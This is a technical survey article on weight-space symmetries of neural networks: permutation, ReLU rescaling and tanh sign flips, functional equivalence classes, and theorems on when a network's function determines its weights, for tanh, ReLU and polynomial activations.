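# Weight-space symmetries and functional equivalence classes of neural networks

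## Weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged

A weight-space symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same for every input. The simplest example is swapping two neurons in the same layer along with all their connections. Researchers have studied these symmetries since about 1990. At first they were interested in training, because each good solution has a great many exact copies. Symmetries also limit what anyone can conclude from an individual weight, since a weight that is large in one network may not be large in another that computes the same function.

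### Networks, parameter settings and functions

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function called the activation function to the result. The output layer only takes weighted sums and adds biases. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The architecture fixes the number of layers and the number of neurons in each layer, called the layer's width.

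A parameter setting is one complete choice of all weights and biases for a fixed architecture. With one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output, the network computes

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ) + c

Here σ is the activation function, wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, bᵢ is its bias, vᵢ is its outgoing weight and c is the output bias. A very small case will do for most of what follows:

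f(x) = 2 ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(x + 2)

This network has one input and two hidden neurons. The first neuron has incoming weight 3, bias −1 and outgoing weight 2, and the second has 1, 2 and −1, in the same order. These six numbers and the output bias, which is zero, make up the network's seven parameters. At x = 1, the first neuron contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and the second contributes 3 × (−1) = −3, so the output is 1.

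Every parameter setting of a network determines a function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call the map from parameter settings to functions the realization map. Several settings can give the same function, and all the settings that give a particular function form an equivalence class. Many papers, including Grillo and Montúfar's, call this class a fibre. The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a page in his online notebook, that observations of inputs and outputs can therefore identify at most the class, not a particular setting within it.

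### Permutation, positive rescaling and sign flips

Permutation reorders the neurons of a hidden layer together with their incoming and outgoing weights. The function stays the same because addition does not depend on order. For any reordering π of 1, …, n, the sum of the terms v_π(i) σ(w_π(i)·x + b_π(i)) has the same terms as the original sum. In the small network, the swap changes six of the seven parameters and gives −ReLU(x + 2) + 2 ReLU(3x − 1), which still equals −3 + 4 = 1 at x = 1. The argument uses no property of σ, so permutation works for every activation function, provided all neurons in the layer share it.

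Positive rescaling is particular to ReLU and its relatives. Choose a number λ > 0, multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ, and divide its outgoing weights by λ. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, give the proof in one line. Because λ is positive, λz has the same sign as z, so ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z), and therefore

(v/λ) ReLU(λw·x + λb) = (v/λ) λ ReLU(w·x + b) = v ReLU(w·x + b)

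Mathematicians call this property of ReLU positive homogeneity. With λ = 10, the neuron 2 ReLU(3x − 1) becomes 0.2 ReLU(30x − 10). At x = 1 that is 0.2 × 20 = 4, as before, and the swapped and rescaled network −ReLU(x + 2) + 0.2 ReLU(30x − 10) again gives 1. The incoming weight has gone from 3 to 30, and λ = 0.001 would have made it 0.003, so rescaling preserves only the weight's sign.

A sign flip reverses the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. With ReLU, this does not preserve the network's function. If we flip the first neuron of the example, 2 ReLU(3x − 1) becomes −2 ReLU(−3x + 1). At x = 1, this term falls from 4 to 0, so the network's output falls from 1 to −3. The old and new functions differ by 2|3x − 1|, so they agree only at x = 1/3.

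Put tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, in place of ReLU and the flip succeeds. This S-shaped function runs from −1 to 1 and is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Hence

(−v) tanh(−w·x − b) = v tanh(w·x + b)

Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). For example, the network 2 tanh(3x − 1) − tanh(x + 2) still gives about 0.933 at x = 1 if its first term is replaced by −2 tanh(−3x + 1). In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) interpret the same identity, written as tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0, as a two-neuron network whose output is always zero, and they turn one description of a function into another by adding or subtracting such networks. Rescaling does not preserve the function of a tanh network, because tanh levels off near 1. Multiplying the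 first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives 0.2 tanh(30x − 10), which is about 0.2 at x = 1, while the original term is about 1.93.

From here on, "standard symmetries" means permutation together with positive rescaling for ReLU networks, and permutation together with sign flips for tanh networks. The orbit of a parameter setting is the set of all parameter settings that the standard symmetries can produce from it.

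### Passing a change through the activation function

All three proofs have the same structure. Write a network with one hidden layer as W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, with the weights collected in matrices and σ acting on each coordinate separately. Suppose an invertible matrix A has a partner B such that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z

Now replace W₁ by AW₁, b₁ by Ab₁ and W₂ by W₂B⁻¹. The new network computes

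W₂B⁻¹σ(A(W₁x + b₁)) + b₂ = W₂B⁻¹Bσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

A symmetry arises whenever applying a transformation A before the activation function has the same effect as applying a transformation B after it, and the next layer's weights can undo B. For permutation, A and B are both the permutation matrix. For rescaling, both are diagonal matrices with positive diagonal entries, and for sign flips, the diagonal entries are 1 and −1. A and B can also differ. For example, if σ(z) = z², multiplying by λ before the activation is the same as multiplying by λ² after it.

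Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, study the full set of matrices A that have such a partner, and prove that the substitution works at any depth, since each layer's B meets the B⁻¹ in the layer after. (Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output further on, restrict the choice: layers that they join must use the same A.)

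They also prove that the list of such matrices is short. For any activation function that is neither constant nor linear, and is differentiable except at finitely many points, A must be a permutation matrix times a diagonal one. The argument is a differentiation. Taking the derivative of σ(Az) = Bσ(z) with respect to coordinate j gives, in row i,

aᵢⱼ σ′((Az)ᵢ) = bᵢⱼ σ′(zⱼ)

If row i of A had a second nonzero entry, in column k, then changing zₖ alone would change the left side for some z, because σ′ is not constant, but not the right side, which depends only on zⱼ. Each row therefore has a single nonzero entry, so no rule of this kind can mix two neurons. It remains to find the scalars λ for which some μ satisfies σ(λz) = μσ(z) for all z. For tanh, letting z grow shows that μ is 1 or −1, and comparing slopes at zero shows that μ = λ, so the only nontrivial scaling is a sign flip.

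The theorem does not apply to linear networks, where σ(z) = z. Their neurons can be blended without changing the function if the outgoing weights are adjusted to match. Without ReLU, the small network is 2(3x − 1) − (x + 2) = 5x − 4. Replacing its two neurons with their sum, 4x + 1, and their difference, 2x − 3, and setting the outgoing weights to 0.5 and 1.5 gives 5x − 4 again. With ReLU, the blended network is 0.5 ReLU(4x + 1) + 1.5 ReLU(2x − 3), which outputs 2.5 at x = 1, while the original network outputs 1.

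| Activation function | Identity behind the symmetry | Changes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, z | A(z) = Az for any matrix | Any invertible blending of a layer's neurons, which includes permutation and rescaling by any nonzero number |
| ReLU, max(0, z) | ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z) for λ > 0 | Permutation, positive rescaling |
| tanh | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) | Permutation, sign flips |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z) | Permutation; sign flips if the next layer's biases change too |
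| GELU, zΦ(z) | None beyond reordering | Permutation |

Published lists disagree about the sigmoid row. Godfrey and colleagues list only permutations, because their rule σ(Az) = Bσ(z) does not allow for the constant 1 in the sigmoid identity. The textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) also counts sign flips, provided the following biases absorb the constant. Since v sigmoid(z) = v − v sigmoid(−z), one adds v to the bias of the receiving neuron after the flip. Both lists are correct under their own definitions, but the wider definition is more useful here because the adjusted network computes exactly the same function.

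GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its graph resembles ReLU's, but it has ReLU's rescaling symmetry only approximately. Godfrey and colleagues show that an exact rescaling would require Φ(λz)/Φ(z) to be constant, which happens only at λ = 1. They also estimate that, for normally distributed inputs, the typical gap between GELU(λz) and λ GELU(z) approaches about 0.127λ as λ grows.

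Some other components produce the same output after certain weight changes, so later weights don't need to be adjusted. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score does not alter the probabilities, so neither does adding the same vector to every row of the weight matrix that produces the scores.

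### Counting the copies

A tanh layer of width n has n! possible orders for its neurons and, independently, two possible signs for each neuron, so n! × 2ⁿ parameter settings give the same function. This is 3,628,800 × 1,024 = 3,715,891,200 settings for n = 10 and about 10¹⁸⁸ for n = 100. With several hidden layers, the total is the product of the layers' counts. The formula assumes that no two neurons in a layer are identical up to sign and that no neuron's weights and bias are all zero, since otherwise some reorderings or sign flips give the same parameter setting.

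A ReLU layer has infinitely many copies of each setting. They fall into n! families, one for each order of the neurons, and within a family there are n continuous scale parameters, one positive number per neuron. For the small network the whole orbit is

(2/λ) ReLU(λ(3x − 1)) − (1/μ) ReLU(μ(x + 2)), with λ > 0 and μ > 0

written in either order. That is two separate two-dimensional sheets in a seven-dimensional space of parameter settings.

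Because weight space contains many equivalent regions, a search could be limited to one of them. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, worked out the algebraic group that permutations and sign flips form in tanh networks, and used it to derive simple equations for a region that is sufficient for a search. Reed and Marks report one test in which a random-search method on a toy problem took about half the time when it was restricted to such a region. They see no reason to impose the restriction on gradient descent, the usual training method, because the regions are identical apart from symmetry and pure gradient descent stays in the one where it starts.

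### Same function, same data, same loss

In this section, "the same function" means that the outputs agree on every possible input. Zhao and colleagues separately define two looser kinds of agreement that are easy to confuse with it.

Two networks can agree on every input in a dataset and still compute different functions. For example, when x is at least 1.5, every ReLU neuron is active in both the original network and the blended network from above, 0.5 ReLU(4x + 1) + 1.5 ReLU(2x − 3), and both compute 5x − 4. They therefore agree on any dataset with no inputs below 1.5, but at x = 1 the blended network outputs 2.5 and the original outputs 1. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that restricting the inputs can only enlarge the set of matching networks, so a theorem that assumes the function is known on its entire domain describes the least possible ambiguity.

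Networks that compute different functions can also have the same loss, the score that training tries to reduce. Zhao and colleagues describe a self-supervised method (one that trains without labels) whose loss depends on the outputs only through the products f(x)·f(x′) for pairs of inputs. Applying the same rotation or reflection to every output leaves these products unchanged. For a network with a single output, the only such transformation that changes the output is a change of sign. Reversing the signs of both outgoing weights in the small network changes f(1) from 1 to −1 but keeps every product f(x)f(x′) the same.

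If two sets of weights define the same function, they give the same outputs on any dataset and have the same loss. Neither matching outputs on a dataset nor matching loss implies that the functions are the same, so an experiment in which two sets of weights reach the same loss is no evidence that they belong to the same equivalence class.

### Generic, irreducible and identifiable settings

A statement holds for generic parameter settings if it is true outside a negligible set of exceptions, where each theorem must specify what "negligible" means. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses a set of generic settings that is open and dense, which means that a small enough change to a generic setting leaves it generic, and that there are generic settings arbitrarily close to any setting. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman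 and Markel) gives explicit conditions for tanh networks. No weight or bias may be zero, no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value, and the ratios between certain weights must avoid a list of simple fractions. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy such conditions with probability one. Training does not draw weights at random, so applying a generic theorem to a trained network requires a further argument.

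A network is irreducible if removing or merging any of its neurons would change its function. Reducible networks have large equivalence classes simply because their redundant neurons allow some weights to vary without changing the function. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values. If two neurons can be merged, their outgoing weights can vary together. In 2 ReLU(3x − 1) + 4 ReLU(6x − 2), the second neuron's output is always twice the first's, so the sum equals 10 ReLU(3x − 1), and any outgoing weights v₁ and v₂ with v₁ + 2v₂ = 10 give the same function.

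A parameter setting is identifiable if its equivalence class contains only its orbit, the settings that the standard symmetries produce from it. The small ReLU network has this property, as one can verify by hand. Its graph is flat at zero up to x = −2, then has slope −1 up to x = 1/3, and slope 5 after that. There are two kinks and two neurons, so any other setting of the same architecture with this graph must have one neuron for each kink. The slope changes by −1 at the first kink and by 6 at the second. A neuron that was active on the left of its kink would contribute a slope of 1 or −6 at the far left. The slope there is zero, but neither of these values is zero, nor is their sum, so both neurons are active on the right. The position of a kink then fixes the ratio of bias to incoming weight, the change of slope fixes the product of incoming and outgoing weight, and the flat part fixes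 the output bias at zero. Only one positive scale per neuron and the order of the two neurons remain free.

Identifiability is a property of a parameter setting, and an architecture can have some settings that are identifiable and others that are not. Gegenfurtner and colleagues stress that finding some identifiable settings does not show that generic settings are identifiable, even if the ones found fill an open region of parameter space.

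Robert Hecht-Nielsen, whom Fefferman and Markel credit with posing the uniqueness problem, asked in 1990 whether the known symmetries are the only changes that preserve a network's function. Petzka and colleagues distinguish a weaker and a stronger form of this question. The weaker form is whether any other transformations preserve the function at every parameter setting of an architecture. The stronger form is whether the equivalence class of a particular setting contains anything outside that setting's orbit. A function-preserving change that leads outside the orbit is a hidden symmetry, and it may preserve the function at few other settings. Proofs of uniqueness exist for large classes of tanh and ReLU networks, but some irreducible ReLU networks have hidden symmetries.

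## Proofs that the function of a tanh or other smooth network determines its weights

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if permutations and sign flips turn one into the other. This answered the stronger form of Hecht-Nielsen's question for these networks. Others later extended the result to other activation functions and to networks of any depth. The proofs for deep tanh networks extend the network's function to complex inputs, where each neuron produces a recognizable pattern of points at which the function becomes infinite.

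### One hidden layer of tanh neurons

With a single input t, hidden neuron i computes tanh(wᵢt + bᵢ) and has outgoing weight vᵢ. The network is irreducible exactly when three conditions hold. No outgoing weight vᵢ is zero. No incoming weight wᵢ is zero, because a neuron with wᵢ = 0 outputs a constant, which could be included in the output bias. No two neurons are equal up to sign, meaning that (wᵢ, bᵢ) ≠ ±(wⱼ, bⱼ) whenever i ≠ j.

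The theorem rests on linear independence. Functions are linearly independent if no weighted sum of them is zero for every input, apart from the sum whose coefficients are all zero. Vlačić and Bölcskei prove the independence of tanh neurons with complex numbers. The formula tanh z = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) also makes sense when z is complex, and tanh z becomes infinite wherever e²ᶻ = −1, which happens at z = iπ(m + ½) for every integer m. Mathematicians call such points poles. The neuron tanh(wt + b) therefore has poles at

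t = (−b + iπ(m + ½))/w

These poles lie on a vertical line in the complex plane that crosses the real axis at −b/w. They are π/|w| apart, and the lowest one above the axis is at height π/(2|w|).

Now suppose that a weighted sum of such neurons, with nonzero coefficients, were constant. The neurons' poles would all have to cancel, because a constant has none. Among the neurons whose poles lie on a given vertical line, one with the largest |w| has a pole closer to the real axis than any pole of a neuron with smaller |w|. Only another neuron with the same −b/w and the same |w| could cancel that pole. But two such neurons are equal up to sign, which irreducibility forbids. The pole therefore remains, so the sum is not constant.

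Two irreducible networks that compute the same function must then match term by term. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of neurons plus a constant, and this total is zero for every t. Wherever a neuron of one network equals a neuron of the other up to sign, the two combine into a single term, whose coefficient is the difference between their outgoing weights once the signs agree. The resulting terms are linearly independent, so every coefficient is zero. A neuron without a matching neuron in the other network would have its own nonzero outgoing weight as its coefficient, so every neuron has a match, and matching neurons have the same outgoing weight up to the same sign. The argument extends to several inputs by restricting them to a line through the origin, because the neurons remain distinct on almost every such line.

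The tanh network 2 tanh(3x − 1) − tanh(x + 2) shows how to read the weights from the poles. One column of poles crosses the real axis at 1/3 with spacing π/3, and the other crosses it at −2 with spacing π. Near a pole t₀, the term v tanh(wt + b) behaves like (v/w)/(t − t₀), so the function also determines the ratio v/w, which is 2/3 for the first column. For that column, the spacing gives |w| = 3 and the crossing point gives −b/w = 1/3, which leaves two possibilities: w = 3, b = −1, v = 2, or the same three numbers with their signs reversed. The equivalence class has 2! × 2² = 8 members. The function of an irreducible tanh network thus determines the size of each weight. Here, the first neuron's incoming weight is 3 or −3 in every member of the class, whereas rescaling can make it any positive number in the ReLU version.

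The theorem also implies that all irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer that compute the same function have the same width. Any tanh network with one hidden layer can be made irreducible by removing and merging neurons, which Petzka and colleagues describe as Sussmann's natural reduction steps. An irreducible network therefore has the fewest neurons that can compute its function, and no reducible setting of the same architecture computes that function. Every irreducible setting is identifiable, with no other condition on the weights.

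### Other activation functions

Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) answered the weaker form of the question for tanh networks of any depth. As Petzka and colleagues restate their theorem, every analytic transformation of weight space that preserves the network's function at all parameter settings is a combination of neuron swaps and sign flips. An analytic transformation is one that a power series describes near each point, and its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. Such a transformation cannot change only special settings while keeping most others fixed, so the theorem does not rule out hidden symmetries at those special settings.

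The matching argument for one hidden layer uses only the facts that tanh is odd and that its shifted and stretched copies are linearly independent. Albertini and Sontag's *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* assumes that the activation function σ has an independence property, meaning that 1, σ(w₁t + b₁), …, σ(wₙt + bₙ) are linearly independent whenever the wᵢ are nonzero and no two pairs (wᵢ, bᵢ) are equal up to sign. The activation z² lacks this property because every copy (wt + b)² is a linear combination of 1, t and t², so the constant function and any three copies are linearly dependent.

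Albertini and Sontag apply the independence property to recurrent networks, in which the neurons' outputs at one moment feed back into the same neurons at the next. They assume that σ is odd and has the independence property, that every neuron receives some external input, and that no two neurons receive it through weights that are equal up to sign. They also assume that the network is observable, meaning that any two different starting states produce different outputs for some input sequence. Two such networks respond identically to all inputs only if permuting neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other. Observability is also necessary, because two starting states with indistinguishable outputs would give two descriptions of one behavior. For continuous-time networks, Albertini and Sontag (1993) add in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* that the outputs also essentially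 determine the activation function, which need not be known in advance.

Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, do not require smoothness. Their activation function may have jumps, but it must be bounded, nonconstant, and level off at both ends. Neruda, in *Feed-forward Neural Networks and Minimal Search Space Learning*, restates their result for one hidden layer as saying that a network's function determines its weights up to the order of the neurons if and only if the activation function is neither self-affine nor affinely recursive. Roughly, a function is self-affine if one altered copy can replace it, as −tanh(−z) replaces tanh(z), and affinely recursive if a sum of several altered copies can.

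The logistic sigmoid is not affinely recursive. A clipped version of ReLU, ρ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)), is, because as Vlačić and Bölcskei point out,

ρ(z) = ½ρ(2z) + ½ρ(2z − 1)

For example, at z = 0.75 the right side is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. Repeating the substitution can turn one neuron into any number of neurons without changing the function. The clipped ReLU is bounded and levels off at both ends like the sigmoid, so the general shape of an activation function doesn't determine whether a network's weights are unique.

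Helmke and Williamson (1992), in *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, describe networks with one hidden layer by rational functions (ratios of polynomials) and derive uniqueness for almost any analytic activation function. Zhang (2024), in *Linear Independence of Generalized Neurons and Related Functions*, characterizes when neurons are linearly independent in networks of any depth, for generic analytic activation functions.

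### Fefferman's proof for any depth

In a deeper network, a neuron's input is a complicated function, so subtracting one network from another no longer gives a simple sum whose terms can be matched. Charles Fefferman found that the layers can still be told apart in the complex plane. Fefferman and Markel outlined the proof in 1993, and Fefferman published the full proof, about fifty pages long, in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994).

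The proof starts by varying one input, t, while holding the others at zero, and looking at one output. Every neuron's output is then a function of t, which can be complex. Fefferman and Markel use tanh(z/2) and also apply it to the output neuron. The formulas below use tanh(z), which only changes the positions of the poles by a factor of two.

Neurons in the first hidden layer have poles in evenly spaced columns, as before. Near a pole t₀ of a first-layer neuron, the neuron's output is approximately A/(t − t₀) for some number A. A second-layer neuron that receives this output with weight w computes

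tanh(wA/(t − t₀) + g(t))

where g collects the contributions of the other neurons and the bias, and stays finite near t₀. This expression has a pole wherever wA/(t − t₀) + g(t) = iπ(m + ½). As t approaches t₀, the first term grows without limit, so the equation has a solution for every large m, and these solutions crowd ever closer to t₀. Each first-layer pole is therefore an accumulation point, a point with infinitely many second-layer poles arbitrarily close to it. The third layer repeats the pattern around each second-layer pole, and so on.

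The function tanh(2 tanh t) is simple enough to check by hand. Its inner tanh has a pole at height π/2 ≈ 1.571 on the imaginary axis. The whole function has poles on the same axis at heights 0.666, 1.169, 1.321, 1.391 and so on, approaching 1.571. The weight 2 can be recovered from the reciprocals of the distances between these poles and 1.571, which are 1.105, 2.491, 4.010 and 5.558. Their successive differences are 1.39, 1.52 and 1.55, and they converge to π/2. In general the differences converge to π/|wA|, where w is the weight and A is the residue of the inner function at its pole. Here A = 1, so |w| = 2.

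Fefferman's reconstruction applies the same procedure to a network about which the observer knows nothing:

1. Collect every point at which the output function has a singularity, meaning a point to which it does not extend smoothly. Keep only the accumulation points of this set, then only the accumulation points of what remains, and repeat. Each round removes one layer, so the number of rounds until nothing is left equals the number of tanh layers.
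2. The last set before the empty one consists of the poles of the first layer. It is a union of evenly spaced columns, one per neuron. The number of columns gives the layer's width, and their spacing and position give its weights and biases up to sign.
3. Around a pole t₀ of a neuron in a layer that is already known, replace t by 1/(t − t₀). The poles of the next layer then form nearly even sequences, one per neuron, and the limiting spacing of each sequence gives the size of the weight between the two neurons. Doing this for every neuron of the known layer gives the width of the next layer and its weights up to sign. The biases and the consistent choice of signs take more work.

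Besides proving identifiability within a fixed architecture, the theorem shows that two networks of different depths or widths cannot compute the same function if both satisfy its conditions.

Fefferman and Markel's sketch omits some difficulties that the full proof has to handle. Several neurons in a layer may share a pole, and their contributions to the next layer may cancel, so that a singularity disappears from the output. The conditions on the weights do not rule this out, so the full proof works with sets that only approximate the expected ones. The full proof also has to establish that the network's function has a single largest region to which it extends. The function √(1 + t²) has no such region, since its value depends on the path taken around the points ±i. A tanh network has one because its singularities form a countable set.

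### Why the proof needs conditions on the weights

Each of Fefferman's generic conditions rules out a case in which the weights might not be recoverable from the singularities, although some conditions exclude more networks than necessary. Requiring nonzero weights excludes networks with a constant output and ensures that each neuron has a sequence of poles around the poles of every neuron that feeds it. Requiring the biases in a layer to be nonzero and to differ in absolute value excludes duplicate neurons.

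The condition on ratios concerns the columns of poles. If two neurons in a layer of width D receive input from the same neuron, the ratio of their weights must not equal any fraction p/q with q between 1 and 100D². Fefferman and Markel use whole numbers to explain why such a condition is needed. The odd integers and the even integers are each evenly spaced, but so is their union, the set of all integers, so it is impossible to tell from the union alone whether it came from one neuron or two. The union of the integers and the multiples of √2, however, has only one natural decomposition.

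The small tanh network violates the ratio condition because its incoming weights are 3 and 1, although Sussmann's theorem covers it. Wide layers cannot meet the condition when weights are stored in single precision, a common format. A single-precision number is an integer below 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, times a power of two. For any two nonzero weights, one of the two ratios is therefore a fraction with a denominator below 2²⁴. In a layer of 410 neurons or more, 100D² exceeds 2²⁴, so every such network in this format belongs to the exceptional set, although weights drawn from a continuous distribution would almost surely avoid it.

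Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, raise a related objection. Fefferman's conditions require every neuron to connect to every neuron of the next layer and every bias to be nonzero, and practitioners would hardly call such networks generic. Vlačić and Bölcskei look for the weakest condition that could guarantee uniqueness. Any such condition must rule out clones, meaning two neurons in a layer with identical incoming weights and biases, because clones make uniqueness impossible for every activation function. They show that ruling out clones is enough for some activation functions, which they construct arbitrarily close to tanh, the sigmoid or the clipped ReLU.

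The result does not extend to the clipped ReLU itself, which has infinitely many clone-free networks whose output is always zero. Yet networks have unique weights under some activation functions that differ from the clipped ReLU by less than a millionth everywhere. Under such a function, two networks whose outputs were identical with the clipped ReLU produce different outputs, though the difference may be tiny. A uniqueness theorem can therefore depend on differences in output that are too small to matter in practice.

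### All irreducible tanh networks

In their 2020 paper, Vlačić and Bölcskei removed Fefferman's extra conditions for tanh. They proved that if two irreducible tanh networks have the same function, and every neuron in each has a path to the output, then the networks differ only by permutation and sign flips. A tanh network is irreducible if no two neurons with inputs from the same set of neurons have incoming weights and biases that are equal up to sign. The theorem holds for any depth and width, and it allows missing connections, connections that skip layers, zero biases, and weights whose ratios are simple fractions.

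Vlačić and Bölcskei reduce the comparison of two networks to a question about one. If two irreducible networks compute the same function but are not related by the known symmetries, one can subtract their outputs, merge the parts they share, and obtain an irreducible network with at least one neuron whose output is always zero. They also prove the converse, so uniqueness is equivalent to the absence of such networks. They compare this to the fact that a linear map sends different vectors to different results exactly when it sends only the zero vector to zero.

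To show that no irreducible tanh network computes the zero function, Vlačić and Bölcskei prove by induction on depth that every irreducible network with one input has at least one pole, whereas the zero function has none. In the induction step, a pole in an earlier layer produces infinitely many poles in the next, as in Fefferman's proof, unless neurons cancel one another's poles. To rule out complete cancellation, they measure how densely the poles lie along straight lines. If two neurons share a positive fraction of their poles along a line, the ratio of their pole spacings must be rational and their deviations from even spacing must agree. Given these restrictions, complete cancellation would contradict irreducibility. For networks with several inputs, they hold all but one input constant, choosing the constants so that the remaining network is still irreducible.

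The sigmoid needs no separate proof because sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), so rescaling the weights and shifting the biases turns any sigmoid network into a tanh network. The theorem also covers an infinite family of sums of shifted tanh functions. For any two or more nonzero numbers α₀, …, αₙ, this family contains an activation function σ for which α₀σ(t) + α₁σ(t + 1) + … + αₙσ(t + n) is constant. This gives networks that use σ additional function-preserving changes, and Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that these changes still account for the entire equivalence class.

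The method fails for ReLU, leaky ReLU, the absolute value and the clipped ReLU, because each of these activations has irreducible zero networks with more than one layer. A proof based on poles cannot be applied to GELU, because GELU and every feedforward network built from it extend to the entire complex plane without poles. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) list tanh, sigmoid and powers among the activations for which identifiability proofs exist, and describe ReLU as a well-known open problem with partial results.

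Shahverdi and colleagues also show what one can learn about weights from a uniqueness theorem. Consider a function with a symmetry, such as

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)

which has the same value at x and −x. Reversing the signs of both incoming weights gives a parameter setting for f(−x), which is the same function, so by uniqueness the new setting must lie in the orbit of the old one. Indeed, the first neuron becomes tanh(−x + 1) = −tanh(x − 1), which is the second neuron with its signs flipped. Shahverdi and colleagues prove the general version: if a network's parameters are identifiable, any symmetry of its function also appears as a symmetry of each layer, where for tanh it permutes neurons and flips signs. This remains true for networks with inactive or redundant neurons, provided that the smaller network without them is identifiable. A symmetry in the weights of such a network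 is therefore a consequence of what the network computes, whichever equivalent setting training has reached.

### Polynomial activations

Neurons that raise their input to a power, σ(z) = zʳ, have no poles and lack the independence property, so proofs about them use algebra. Their standard symmetries are permuting the neurons and rescaling a neuron, which multiplies its incoming weights by any nonzero number a and divides its outgoing weights by aʳ. Whether these are the only symmetries depends on the relation between the power r and the widths.

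With two inputs, two neurons, one output and r = 2, they are not. The function x² + y² also equals

(x cos θ + y sin θ)² + (−x sin θ + y cos θ)²

for every angle θ, so its equivalence class contains a continuous family of hidden symmetries. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, give a sufficient condition for generic weights to be unique in a network with n₀ inputs, n₁ ≥ 2 hidden neurons and n₂ outputs, and no biases:

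r ≥ (2n₁ − min(n₂, n₁)) / (min(n₁, n₀) − 1)

In the example, where n₀ = n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 1, the bound is 3, so the weights are unique with cubic activations but not with quadratic ones. With a second output, the bound drops to 2. The two outputs are then different combinations of the same squares, and few choices of squares fit both.

For deeper networks, Usevich and colleagues prove a weaker property, finite identifiability, which means that the equivalence class of a generic setting may contain several orbits, but only finitely many. Their main theorem shows that a deep network is finitely identifiable if every pair of consecutive weight layers is finitely identifiable on its own, with the pair's number of inputs reduced to the smallest width up to that point. If the widths never increase from input to output, squares are enough in every layer, except that the last hidden layer needs cubes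 when there is only one output. Networks that widen again after a narrow layer may need higher powers.

Massarenti and Mella (2025) prove in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* that generic weights are unique up to permutation and rescaling, with no other orbits, if every layer, including the output, has at least two neurons and each hidden layer of width n uses a power of at least 2n − 1. Usevich and colleagues had already shown that the number of orbits is finite under the same bounds. A layer of ten neurons would need the 19th power, and three such layers would produce a polynomial of degree 19³ = 6,859, so the guarantee covers networks very different from those people train. The condition on networks that never widen is much easier to meet.

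Counting parameters is not enough to predict which networks have hidden symmetries. In a network with three inputs, five neurons that compute z⁴ and one output, generic weights have continuous families of equivalents beyond rescaling, even though the parameter count is consistent with at most finitely many. The network has 20 weights, of which five only set the neurons' scales. That leaves 15, as many as the coefficients of a fourth-degree polynomial in three variables with no lower-degree terms. But the network's functions form a set with fewer than 15 dimensions, because this architecture is one of the few exceptions to the Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem, a classical result on sums of powers that Massarenti and Mella use as their model.

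General polynomials, with several powers of z, usually lose the rescaling symmetry. For z² + z³, multiplying z by a multiplies the two terms by a² and a³, so no single factor can undo both unless a = 1. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) proves that, for a generic polynomial activation of high enough degree and at least two neurons in each layer before the output, a generic setting of the weights has only finitely many equivalents. The proof picks a polynomial with very few nonzero terms, so that parts of the network's output coincide with the outputs of networks that use a single power and the same weights. Since polynomials can approximate any continuous activation function on a bounded range of inputs, the theorem applies to activations arbitrarily close to ReLU or GELU there. However, as in the clipped ReLU example, uniqueness for a nearby activation function does not imply uniqueness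 for the original.

### Exact outputs and exceptional weights

All these proofs assume that the function is known exactly, and most assume that it is known at every input. For tanh, sigmoid and polynomial networks, exact outputs on any small open region would be enough, because these functions are analytic and their values there determine them everywhere. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, construct finite sets of inputs whose exact outputs are enough to recover the weights of irreducible tanh and sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

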